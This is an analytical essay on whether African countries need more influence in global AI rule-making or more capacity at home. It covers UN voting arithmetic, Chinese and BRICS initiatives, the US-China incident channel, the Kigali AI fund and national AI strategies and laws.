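| China–BRICS AI Development and Cooperation Center | China announced it in 2024 | Links between researchers and companies in BRICS countries | South Africa, Egypt and Ethiopia belong to BRICS |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | China proposed it in July 2025, with Shanghai as its likely base | Cooperation on AI development and rules | Developing countries are a main audience |

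Zambia's role is the clearest sign of African interest in the first of these. The most prominent African supporter of China's AI plan for BRICS is Ramaphosa, who backed it on 13 September while also warning of AI's risks (Patel (2026), in *Ramaphosa Backs China's Brics AI plan, warns against risks*). South Africa gets more from a BRICS plan than most of the continent, since few African countries are members.

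Ramaphosa supports the plan, but China may not support everything he wants. He asked the same summit for independent scientific evaluation of AI, which would be of limited use if it left out Chinese developers. China's 2023 initiative strongly emphasizes national sovereignty, and a government can support a UN role on those terms while refusing to let foreign inspectors into its companies.

### What African countries could gain from China, and what they would risk

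The most immediate gain would be money and infrastructure. At the China–Africa summit in Beijing in September 2024, Xi pledged 360 billion yuan, about 50 billion dollars, over three years in credit, aid and company investment. The plans included a digital technology cooperation centre and 20 digital projects. More than half of the money was credit that African governments have to repay, and only a small part of the total was for digital technology.

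Chinese companies also release many capable open models, which could make an African country less dependent on its supplier than subscribing to an American model would. But a university in Lusaka that ran one would have to check it for political censorship and security flaws, and would still depend on the developer for the next version.

The World AI Cooperation Organization could give African governments influence as well as technology, especially if they joined early enough to help write its rules. But China would probably host the headquarters and pay a large share of the costs, which could give it more influence over the agenda than its vote alone would. African governments would be in a better position if they joined on condition that the organization published its accounts and reserved a fixed share of leadership posts for Africans.

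Chinese-built infrastructure carries security risks too. China paid for and built the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa, which opened in 2012. In 2018 the French newspaper Le Monde reported that the building's computers had sent data to servers in Shanghai every night for five years. China denied this, and Moussa Faki Mahamat, then chair of the African Union Commission, dismissed it. Even if the report was wrong, a government that cannot inspect its own computer systems has to trust the company that installed them, whether that company is Chinese or American.

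African governments can use both American and Chinese technology. They could run a Chinese open model in an American company's data centre, or use American models for hospitals and Chinese equipment for mobile networks. If one supplier raised its prices or cut off access, they could switch to the other, as long as their contracts let them take their data with them. But using two suppliers costs more and needs more skilled staff. It could also displease Washington, because one stated aim of Trump's export order is to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries.

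## Whether a bigger voice at the UN would change AI rules

African governments and their allies have enough votes in the General Assembly to pass a resolution on AI over American objections. That gives them influence over what the UN discusses and negotiates. But AI developers would have to change what they do only if governments with power over them turned the result into law, and in 2026 those governments were mostly making their rules outside the UN.

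### From a speech to a resolution

In September, South Africa's ambassador to the UN asked the Assembly to commit the world to developing a framework for AI. To turn that request into a decision, South Africa would first have to write a draft resolution. A weak draft would have governments merely recognise that a framework is needed, while a strong one would have them set up a committee of all member states to negotiate it by a fixed date.

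Any member can submit a draft resolution alone, but other governments take it more seriously if it has many sponsors. South Africa would probably start with the African Group and then try the Group of 77. Each new supporter might ask for changes, so a draft usually gets vaguer as it gains supporters.

South Africa would also have to choose where to submit a draft resolution. The Assembly has six main committees, and all 193 members sit on each. The Second Committee deals with economic development and the First with disarmament, which includes military AI. Sponsors can also go straight to the full Assembly, as the United States did with its AI resolution in March 2024. More than 120 other countries co-sponsored that text and it passed without a vote, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024).

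A new negotiating committee would need staff, interpreters and meeting rooms, so UN officials would estimate the cost before the vote, as they did for an African Group draft on tax in 2024 (United Nations' *Concluding Its Session, Second Committee Approves 4 Resolutions, 2 Decisions*). If the draft creating the new body passed in committee, the full Assembly would then vote on it, usually in December.

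Ghana's campaign on slavery shows how quickly an African country can win a vote in the General Assembly. In September 2025, President John Dramani Mahama told the Assembly that Ghana would introduce a motion on the slave trade. Six months later, the Assembly voted 123 to 3, with 52 abstentions, to declare the trafficking and enslavement of Africans the gravest crime against humanity, according to the Swiss foreign ministry's voting record, *Abstimmungsverhalten der CH in der 80 UNO GV*. Mahama had promised a specific motion, and no African leader is reported to have done the same for AI in 2026.

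### The votes needed

If all 193 members voted yes or no, the arithmetic would be:

- The African Group has 54 votes, or 28 per cent of the total.
- A simple majority is 97 votes, so African governments would need 43 more.
- A two-thirds majority is 129 votes, so they would need 75 more.

The General Assembly can pass most resolutions by a simple majority. It needs a two-thirds majority for "important questions", which include peace and security, the budget and anything else that members vote to treat as important. A framework for civilian AI would probably need only a simple majority, though its opponents could try to have it classed as an important question.

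The Group of 77 has 134 members, and all except Palestine can vote in the Assembly. Those 133 could reach a simple majority or a two-thirds majority without any votes from European Union countries, but they could lose only four of their own votes and still have two-thirds.

In practice the thresholds are usually lower, because the Assembly leaves abstentions out when it calculates a majority. The table shows the results of five recent votes.

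| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | Share of yes and no votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax cooperation, Second Committee, November 2023 | 125 | 48 | 9 | 72% |
| Members of the Scientific Panel, full Assembly, February 2026 | 117 | 2 | 2 | 98% |
| Illegal trade in small arms, First Committee, October 2026 | 178 | 1 | 0 | 99% |
| Tax cooperation, Second Committee, November 2026 | 129 | 3 | 53 | 98% |
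| Russia's draft on AI governance, Second Committee, November 2026 | 79 | 57 | 47 | 58% |

All five passed, but Russia's AI draft would have failed under a two-thirds rule, which would have required 91 votes from the 136 governments that voted yes or no.

South Africa could not count on all 54 African votes either. In 2025 Burundi joined the United States, Israel, North Korea and Russia in voting against a resolution on military AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Burundi and the Central African Republic also opposed a text on the risks of using AI in the command of nuclear weapons, which the Assembly adopted by 118 votes to 9 (United Nations). Losing two or three African votes would rarely decide the result, but it would matter more if many developing countries abstained.

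### What a resolution could require of AI developers

If South Africa's strong draft passed with 130 votes, the Assembly could create the negotiating committee, give it a deadline and pay for its meetings. It could also ask the Secretary-General to set out options for testing AI models, and invite companies to report serious incidents to the UN.

The resolution could not make a company accept the invitation. OpenAI could keep an incident secret from the UN, refuse to let UN experts test a model and release the model the next day without breaking the resolution. The Assembly could urge the United States to pass a law against this, but Congress could ignore the request.

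If the committee eventually produced a treaty, the governments that joined it could agree, for example, to let public bodies buy only models whose developers report serious incidents. American companies would then have to comply or lose those sales, even if the United States stayed out. A treaty with the European Union, India, Brazil and most of Africa would cover a large share of their customers, but they might choose not to comply with one that had only African members.

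A more optimistic view is that resolutions can lead to binding law. The 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights was a non-binding resolution, and governments later wrote much of it into two binding treaties. But they did not adopt those treaties until 1966, and another 18-year delay would be very long for AI.

### What happened at the UN after September

No African government is reported to have submitted its own AI draft between October and early December 2026, so South Africa's request for a commitment to a global framework led to no draft and no vote.

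South Africa was active on other subjects. With Japan and Colombia, it sponsored the small-arms draft that the First Committee approved on 29 October. Only the United States voted against the resolution, which had passed by consensus every year from 2022 to 2025, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*小型武器の非合法取引決議案、国連第一委で採択 賛成178、米国だけが反対*, 2026). South Africa's diplomats know how to get a text through the Assembly, so the lack of an AI draft was probably due to priorities or timing.

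Russia submitted a draft on AI. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the text would have the Assembly affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss civilian AI in development, and address support for the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. The Russian state news site Vesti reports that the sponsors also wanted to widen developing countries' access to AI and prevent a few states or companies from monopolizing it. African leaders had asked for much the same in September.

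Yet Burkina Faso was the only African country to co-sponsor the draft, alongside Belarus, North Korea and Nicaragua, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026). News reports do not give the number of African governments that voted for it, but support among developing countries was clearly uneven. Russia, Belarus and Mexico backed the draft and are not in the Group of 77. At most 76 of the 79 yes votes could therefore have come from the group, so at least 57 of its 133 voting members did not support the text.

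Many of the stated objections were about procedure. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, objected that the text broke with a previous commitment and tried to shape a different UN process on digital policy before its substantive talks had started, EconoTimes reports. Canada, Australia and New Zealand also said their concerns were mainly procedural. The United States said the text favoured particular technologies and approaches. Some governments may not have wanted to vote for a Russian text, though none of those quoted said so.

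Zambia gave the most useful explanation from an African point of view. It abstained because nobody had secured the money for developing countries to take part meaningfully in the second Global Dialogue. Zambia co-chairs China's group on AI capacity-building, so it is not hostile to a UN role in AI. It wanted a practical problem solved, and travel for a few dozen delegations would cost little compared with anything else African governments have asked for.

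The full Assembly was due to consider Russia's draft in December. If it passes, little will change, since the Panel and the Dialogue already exist.

The committee's other votes that week suggest an African draft could do much better. EconoTimes reported that a text on trade and development passed by 134 votes to 3, and one on a new international economic order by 130 to 51. Around 130 governments seem willing to back developing countries' positions on the economy even when the United States objects. The United States opposed many texts that week, including some on cities and farming, so its vote against an AI draft would hardly be an unusual obstacle.

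### Where rules for AI developers were being made

Jannie Zaaiman, who heads TICON Africa, a technology confederation, says AI governance is developing in several centres at once. He thinks African countries are more likely to adopt standards they had little part in shaping than to be shut out (Zaaiman, in *AI rules are being written now*). In 2026 that fairly described the rules that applied to the biggest developers.

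The European Union's AI Act covers companies that sell AI in the EU, wherever they are based. It requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, and adds safety duties for the most capable models. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents to the state. China has rules for generative AI, and South Korea has passed a general AI law.

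African governments had no vote on any of these laws. Africans still benefit somewhat, because a developer that fixes a dangerous model to satisfy European officials will probably sell the fixed version in Lagos too. But an incident report under California's law goes to state officials, who have no particular reason to warn a bank in Nairobi.

African countries can try to influence this kind of law-making through technical standards, which lawmakers and regulators often rely on. According to African Business' *Africa stakes its claim in global AI governance*, African countries make up a quarter of the members taking part in AI work at ISO, the international standards body. That is close to Africa's share of UN membership, but it does not show how much of the standards African experts write, which depends on whether their governments or employers can pay for years of technical meetings.

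**Coalitions of like-minded states.** The appeal from Finland and Norway and the Paris Call for AI Security both aim for stricter evaluation or safety principles for advanced AI. It is unclear how many African leaders supported them. The Council of Europe's AI treaty is further along and already open for signature. The United States, Japan and several Latin American countries helped negotiate it, but no African country did.

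A country can also be shut out of a smaller group. South Africa belongs to the G20, but in November 2025 President Donald Trump said he would not invite it to the 2026 summit in Florida. The Assembly is much slower and weaker than the G20, but no host can exclude a member over a quarrel.

At a summit in Washington in late September, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold talks on AI in November, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House called it a channel for "SI incidents", using Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while China's announcement referred to AI, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

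On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US-China AI channel was for rapid warnings about serious incidents. The talks would also cover how to assess advanced models before release and keep humans in control of them (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026)). President Cyril Ramaphosa had proposed a very similar agenda to BRICS, including independent evaluation, human control and incident reporting. Nobody has suggested that Washington took the idea from him, and both were probably reacting to the same incidents that summer.

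A week after Bessent's speech, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Nor had they announced any new duties for companies. In an opinion article for the Chinese outlet Caixin on 24 November, Gilad Abiri argued that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. If they agreed on that, they could enforce it on most of the world's leading developers without asking anyone else.

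African states had no part in the arrangement. If an American model broke into a power company in Ghana, the United States might warn China but not Ghana. African governments have little chance of joining the talks, but they could reasonably ask the United States and China to pass on warnings to anyone affected. Passing on warnings would take little effort and would not require the two governments to share control of the channel.

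The Center on International Cooperation suggests that these smaller efforts might eventually come together in UN processes open to all member states. That is possible, and it would make African votes more valuable, but African governments would be entering the discussion after others had settled most of the definitions.

### The UN tax negotiations

The best evidence that African governments can use the Assembly to start making global rules comes from tax. For decades, rich countries led the writing of international tax rules through the OECD. In 2022 the African Group proposed a resolution to begin tax talks at the UN, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote. A year later the group asked for a framework convention.

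Britain tried to weaken the 2023 African text on international tax cooperation with an amendment, which the Second Committee rejected by 107 votes to 55. The committee then approved the text by 125 votes to 48 (VATupdate's *UN Second Committee approves draft resolutions on international tax cooperation* (2023)). Most of the world's richest countries voted against it but could not stop the process.

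Opposition then shrank. The 2024 text, which Nigeria introduced for the African Group, had only nine votes against it, including those of the United States, Britain and Japan, according to RegFollower (2024). In November 2026 only the United States, Israel and Argentina voted no, while 53 countries abstained (EconoTimes' *UN committee approves 12 draft resolutions on development* (2026)). The European Union still complained that the draft did not describe the negotiations neutrally, so the abstentions don't mean that rich countries now like the proposal. But once the talks were going ahead, most of their opponents preferred to take part.

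The same thing could happen with AI. If an African draft resolution to negotiate a framework passed by a wide margin, European governments would probably join the negotiations even if they had voted against it. Many of them already want common rules, so they might be easier to persuade than they were on tax.

The tax negotiations also show how slow this route is. The negotiators are due to present their texts to the Assembly in late 2027, five years after the African Group's first resolution, and countries must then ratify them. So far, the African Group has changed where governments negotiate tax rules, but no company pays more tax because of it. The United States left the talks in February 2025.

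American absence would probably hurt an AI treaty more than a tax treaty, because a tax treaty can work partly through the countries where companies make their sales. Kenya can tax an American company's Kenyan business, and a treaty would help it agree with other governments on how much of the profit it may tax. But Kenya cannot inspect a model in California or make the developer delay its release. It can only set conditions for using the model in Kenya.

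African governments also had a clearer common interest in tax, since almost all wanted more revenue from multinational companies. They have not agreed on anything as simple for AI. Nigeria asked for partnership while South Africa asked for oversight, and a draft written to satisfy both could have little substance.

An older African campaign, against the trade in toxic waste, did end in a binding rule. In the late 1980s, European companies were dumping dangerous waste in Africa, including thousands of drums in the Nigerian port of Koko. African governments wanted a ban on such exports, but the Basel Convention, a treaty negotiated through the UN in 1989, mainly required exporters to get the receiving country's consent. So African governments adopted their own treaty in Bamako in 1991, which banned imports of hazardous waste into Africa, and kept pressing for a wider ban with other developing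 countries. Members of the Basel Convention agreed in 1995 to ban exports from rich countries to poorer ones, and the ban took effect in 2019.

African governments had considerable leverage over waste because ships had to unload it in their ports. Even so, the wider ban took thirty years, the United States never joined the convention, and some illegal waste still gets through. AI models don't have to pass through a port, and governments would find it hard to block online chatbots. They have more control over what their own hospitals, schools and ministries buy. A common African purchasing rule would be the nearest equivalent to the Bamako treaty, and they could adopt one without waiting for the UN.

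### Results that would show that voice matters

The next test will be the "common understandings" that governments are supposed to agree on around the Global Dialogue in May 2027. African governments could propose including a specific commitment, such as a duty to warn, within three days, any country affected by a serious AI incident. Rwanda will chair the Group of 77 that year and could try to win the whole bloc's support for the proposal.

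If the final text only repeated that all countries should be represented, it would achieve no more than what governments already agreed in the 2024 Global Digital Compact. If it included the warning duty with a deadline, African governments would have changed a UN text, but AI rules would change only if someone made developers or their home governments follow it. For example, the EU could add the duty to its own law, or the United States and China could use their channel to warn other countries.

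Who first proposed a rule would also matter. If the United States started sharing warnings because an American model had damaged a hospital in Britain, African diplomats could take little credit. The most convincing evidence of their influence would be a duty that African governments proposed first, that the United States or the EU had not planned to adopt, and that later led a developer to warn an African country about a fault the developer would otherwise have kept secret.

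## Whether the main shortage is influence abroad or capacity at home

A warning about a dangerous fault in an AI model does little good in a country where no official knows which hospitals use the model or can make them stop. African governments could fix that without a new UN text. If most of their problems with AI are of this kind, they would gain more from paying regulators and training staff than from winning seats abroad. The opposing view is that they can't build much capacity at home while borrowing is so expensive and foreign companies own the chips and models.

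### Starting from the problem

Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, a member of the UN's Scientific Panel, leads Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya. During High-Level Week he told UN News that African countries should begin by asking "what problems we want to solve first". They should assess the infrastructure, technology and data they need only after that, according to allAfrica's *Africa Needs Its Own AI Solutions, Not Borrowed Ones, Says Expert* (2026). He also wanted countries to learn from each other's successes "instead of each starting from scratch".

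Suppose a health ministry wants fewer women to die in childbirth. If it starts from the problem, it may find that rural clinics miss danger signs, and that a simple program on a nurse's phone would help more than the chatbot or data centre it might otherwise buy by starting from the technology. The program would need much less computing power, and the ministry would know what to measure afterwards.

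This approach works less well for resources that many projects share. No single clinic program justifies a new power line or a university course in machine learning, though a hundred might. Tadesse also works for a company that sells cloud services and AI, so he has less reason than most to worry about who owns the technology. But his advice costs little to follow, and he did not present it as a reason to give up on global rules.

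Governments can also use laws they already have. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) suggests building on data protection, cybersecurity, consumer protection and competition law. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026), which compares South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt, finds that existing rules in all four may require some risk assessment, security and accountability from organisations that use AI.

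Some African regulators are willing to use their powers. Nigeria fined Meta 220 million dollars (Raji, *Enforcement of Data Protection Laws in Africa*, 2026). In July 2025 a Ugandan court jailed a director of a digital lender for using personal data without consent (WeeTracker, *Africa Data Watchdogs Hand Down Fines, Prison Terms As Enforcement Ramps Up*, 2026). These cases were about data rather than AI safety, but the Meta fine shows that an African government can penalise a large foreign company under its own law.

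Public purchasing is another option, and the African Union's AI strategy recommends that governments review their standards for buying AI. No continental standard sets out how to test AI tools for financial services before people use them, according to *Context-Aware Pre-Deployment Evaluation of AI Systems* (2026). African central banks could write one together without going through the UN.

### Kenyan criticism of Ruto

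Some Kenyan journalists questioned whether President William Ruto practises at home what he demands abroad. *Ruto's UNGA message collides with reality at home*, by Thiong'o, contrasts his call for UN and financial reform with conditions in Kenya, and its listed topics include police abductions. *Ruto's UN reform push faces scrutiny*, by Kamau, covers the same demands. Muinde doubted Ruto's sincerity but found his arguments plausible "to a great extent". None of the three headlines or summaries mentions AI, and neither do reports of the speech.

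The Standard's *Doublespeak* had made the same complaint a year earlier. It quoted Ruto telling the Assembly that kidnappings had fallen sharply in Haiti, where Kenya led a security mission, and contrasted this with human rights groups' reports that more than 80 people, mainly young activists critical of him, had been abducted in Kenya.

A leader's bad record at home affects how much other governments trust that leader, but it doesn't make the leader's demands wrong. Africa has no permanent seat on the Security Council, for example, no matter who governs Kenya. On AI, the fair comparison is between what a government asks of others and what it has done about AI itself, and South Africa is more open to criticism on that basis than Kenya.

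### The count of strategies and laws

The best recent counts come from three organisations based in Africa or working there. Lawyers Hub, a Kenyan law and technology organisation, had 97 researchers score all 54 African states on 80 indicators each, as described in *Bridging the Gap*. CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, maps data protection laws in *Data Governance Across Africa* (2026). TechTrendsKE's *45 African Countries Have Enacted Data Protection Legislation, Yellow Card Report* (2026) reports a count by the financial technology company Yellow Card.

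| Measure | African countries, out of 54 |
|---|---|
| Adopted a national AI strategy or framework | About 15 or 16 |
| Drafting one | 24 |
| Have a data protection law | 44 or 45 |
| Have a working data protection regulator | 37 to 39 |
| Have a general AI law in force | None reported |

Older counts of data protection laws are lower partly because more countries have since passed one. Djibouti, the Gambia and Burundi did so between June 2025 and January 2026, according to Tech Economy's *Paradigm Initiative calls out African countries yet to enact data protection laws*. The number of AI strategies is rising too. Ghana and Zimbabwe launched theirs in spring 2026, and Gabon was still finalising its own at the end of November (Whitehead, 2026, *Gabon Moves to Finalise National AI Strategy for 2026–2030*).

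An AI strategy can be little more than a list of aims. *Building Capacity for Artificial Intelligence in Africa* (2025) reports that at least twelve African countries had strategies in 2025, but only three had fully developed AI policy frameworks. Kenya and Ethiopia have put forward draft binding laws, according to allAfrica's *AI Regulation in Africa* (2026), an analysis by Kinfe Yilma and Grace Mutung'u.

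The data protection figures show that many African governments can pass laws and set up regulators. However, *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) calls data protection laws insufficient to regulate AI because they protect only the privacy of personal data. For instance, a program that recommends the wrong dose of a drug could kill a patient without misusing anyone's data.

Lawyers Hub found that every African region scored highest on strategy and lowest on implementation. Budgets reserved for AI, independent oversight bodies and ways to measure progress were very rare. Lawyers Hub concluded that the next phase should be "about budgets and staff, not more documents". This is the strongest evidence that the main shortage is at home, but a low implementation score could mean that a government didn't try or that it couldn't afford the staff.

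### The Africa AI Fund

The fund that African governments announced in Kigali in April 2025 is a good test, because they set its target of 60 billion dollars themselves. That sum is a goal, though headlines often treat it as a pledge. CIPESA writes that the declaration "aims to mobilise" that amount, and Crystal Rugege, who runs a technology policy centre in Rwanda, spoke of "ambitions to raise" it, according to The New Times' *What the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence means*. The money would come from public, private and philanthropic sources (ITWeb Africa's *Africa plans to establish a $60 billion AI fund*).

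The record by early December 2026 is short:

- **Target:** 60 billion dollars.
- **Pledged:** no contributor has publicly committed a specific sum, as far as reports show.
- **Raised:** no sum reported.
- **Spent:** no sum reported.

The last detailed account of the fund, News Ghana's *Africa’s US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality* (January 2026), describes it as existing largely on paper, with no binding formula for contributions and no public timetable. It was also unclear what powers the council overseeing the fund would have. In May 2025, a Senegalese official had blamed the lack of progress on poor transparency about how the fund would be run. A Moroccan official was more hopeful because someone had at least worked out the cost.

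Both sides can cite the fund as evidence. African governments could have written its rules without anyone's permission, but nine months later they had not done so. Clear rules alone, however, would not have raised $60 billion from governments already short of money.

The Kigali fund is separate from the similarly named "AI Africa Fund", a private fund from Enza Capital, an investment firm in Nairobi. *Enza Capital Reaches $21m First Close for AI Africa Fund* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the firm had raised about 21 million dollars for it by November. Its target is 60 million dollars, a thousandth of the Kigali figure. The African Development Bank's AI 10 Billion Initiative is also separate, so progress on it doesn't count towards the Kigali target.

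### Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa

These three countries have some of Africa's largest technology industries, so they should find it easier than most to turn plans into results.

| Country | Main promises at home | AI policy in December 2026 | AI law | Request abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Fibre, data centres, local datasets and training | Strategy for 2025–2030, with a plan for carrying it out | Bill before Parliament | UN and financial reform; none on AI reported |
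| Nigeria | High-performance computing, research centres and support for startups | Strategy dated 2025 | Several bills proposed | Partnership on AI |
| South Africa | Infrastructure, skills, research and ethical governance | 2024 framework; fuller draft policy withdrawn | None reported | Independent evaluation of AI and a stake in the rules |

Kenya's plans are the easiest to check. The government wants to lay more than 100,000 kilometres of optical fibre by 2027, according to Williams's *Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda publish national AI plans* (2026). The first two phases reached all 47 counties, and the current one is meant to reach 1,450 smaller areas. Kenya's AI bill would create an AI commissioner, sort systems into four risk levels and require developers to label AI-generated content, according to Tech Hive Advisory's *Bimonthly Update on Privacy in Africa (March & April 2026)* (2026).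 If Parliament passes the bill, the next thing to check is how many people the commissioner can hire.

Nigeria's strategy names health and agriculture as the first areas for public pilots. In June its digital minister, Bosun Tijani, launched a vision for a National AI Trust, which he described as the first institution of its kind in the world (Whitehead (2026), in *Nigeria Launches Vision for National AI Trust*). The Trust is not yet a staffed institution. The best evidence of Nigeria's capacity is its record of enforcing existing law, including the fine on Meta.

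South Africa has the widest gap between its demands abroad and its policy at home. In spring 2026 the cabinet published a draft national AI policy for comment, but the government withdrew it because it contained false material made up by an AI system. *South Africa Left Off World Bank's Global AI Strategy Map* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the country was therefore missing from the bank's map of national AI strategies in August. A month later President Cyril Ramaphosa asked BRICS for independent scientific evaluation of AI.

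The episode is embarrassing, and it supports the view that governments should first get their own staff to check what AI produces. It is weaker evidence about South Africa's wider capacity. The country has a large share of Africa's data centres and ranked first in Africa on the 2024 Global Index on Responsible AI, though with a score of only 27.61 out of 100, according to News Ghana. A government can also be right that global checks are needed even if it handles its own policy badly.

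Budgets are harder to compare because reports on the three countries' plans give no AI spending figures to set against the promises. *Context-Aware Pre-Deployment Evaluation of AI Systems* describes AI-specific allocations across the continent as minimal. That probably understates what governments spend on AI capacity, because fibre and university courses usually come under other parts of the budget. In November Ramaphosa backed a 100-million-rand fund for AI startups, roughly 6 million dollars, but entrepreneurs planned it and it isn't a government budget (Whitehead (2026), in *Ramaphosa Backs Planned R100m AI Startup Fund After Silicon Valley Visit*).

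Morocco has been more ambitious. It plans a $256 million startup fund as part of a push to develop AI at home and import less of it, according to *Morocco Plans $256m Fund for AI Startups* (Whitehead, 2026). If the money arrives, it will show that at least some African governments can pay for a serious programme without waiting for the UN.

### What a government cannot fix alone

Most African governments have less room to spend than Morocco. Public debt across the continent averaged 66 per cent of national income in 2024, and more than 20 countries were in debt distress or at high risk of it, according to African Development Bank figures that News Ghana cites. Several governments that had promised money for AI were cutting spending on health and education. Africa falls 68 to 100 billion dollars short on infrastructure funding each year, more than the entire Kigali target.

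Interest rates make the problem worse. Suppose two governments each borrow 100 million dollars for a data centre and repay it in equal yearly instalments over ten years:

- At 4 per cent interest, a government pays about 12.3 million dollars a year, or 123 million in total.
- At 12 per cent, it pays about 17.7 million a year, or 177 million in total.

At these illustrative rates, the second government pays 54 million dollars more for the same building and chips. It also has less money left to replace the chips, which may be out of date well before it repays the loan.

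Critics can reasonably tell Ruto to attend to problems at home, but foreign lenders help determine what it costs to fix some of them. Giving African countries more say over international lending might therefore do more for AI in Africa than a seat on an AI body. It would not remove the whole difference in borrowing costs, since lenders also charge more when they doubt that a government will repay.

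Foreign ownership is the other limit. African countries depend on foreign companies for cloud computing, advanced chips and undersea cables, Lawyers Hub reports. A Kenyan ministry can choose its supplier and write a strict contract, but it can't make an American company keep selling if the US government forbids it. Foreign investment can relieve the shortage of money without changing who controls the technology. For example, the United Arab Emirates said in 2025 that it would invest $1 billion in AI infrastructure and services across Africa (Peyton, 2025, *UAE Announces $1 Billion Initiative to Expand AI in Africa*).

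Lawyers Hub concludes that most African countries could control computing power, data and rules only by working in groups of neighbouring countries. West Africa already has a binding regional data framework, and Morocco and Egypt are building computing capacity. East African ministers adopted a declaration on AI in 2026. Regional cooperation requires influence over neighbours, which is easier to get than influence over Washington, but each government must also pay its share.

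The treatment of data workers shows how international rules and action at home can depend on each other. Many Africans label data for AI companies or remove disturbing material from online platforms. If one country required better conditions on its own, companies might move the work to a neighbouring country. In June 2026 the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, adopted a convention on decent work in the platform economy, but African governments have to ratify and enforce it before it can help these workers. Lawyers Hub found that no African AI strategy it assessed explicitly covers the conditions of data labellers or platform workers.

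### Which figures support each side

Africa's share of seats on new advisory bodies is already close to its share of the world's population. Africans hold eight seats on the Scientific Panel and eight of the 44 seats (18 per cent) on the AI for Good Global Commission (Whitehead (2026), in *Africa Takes Eight Seats on New AI for Good Global Commission*). Lawyers Hub estimates that only 3 per cent of the world's AI talent lives in Africa, and the continent's share of data-centre capacity is even smaller. Capacity therefore seems scarcer than seats. But neither body makes rules, and Africans have no seats in the talks between the United States and China.

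The differences within Africa also point towards causes at home. Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Egypt received more than 83 per cent of the continent's AI startup funding in the first quarter of 2025, according to an African Union commissioner quoted by News Ghana. A lack of influence abroad that all 54 countries share can't explain why these four attract so much more funding than the rest. Market size explains part of the gap, and government policy may explain some of it too. The lack of influence could still explain why even these four are far behind the United States.

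The figures on debt and foreign ownership support the other side. Debt and foreign ownership matter most for expensive things such as data centres and power lines. They are a weaker excuse for failing to check a policy document or publish a fund's rules.

The evidence so far suggests that capacity at home matters more for rules on how Africans use AI, because governments can already make and enforce many of those rules. It also suggests that influence abroad matters more when the danger comes from how a foreign company builds or tests a powerful model.

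Money is the hardest part to classify as a matter of influence abroad or capacity at home, and better spending records would help. If ministries left approved AI money unspent, they would lack staff and management. If they had sound projects ready but could borrow only at 12 per cent, they would lack affordable finance.

Kenya's bill could provide another test. If Parliament passes it and gives the new commissioner the necessary powers, the commissioner could ask a foreign developer for the results of safety tests on a model that Kenyan hospitals use. If nobody in the office could interpret the results, Kenya would first need trained staff. If the office had the staff but the company refused to share the results, even at the risk of losing its Kenyan customers, Kenya would need help from governments with more power over that company.
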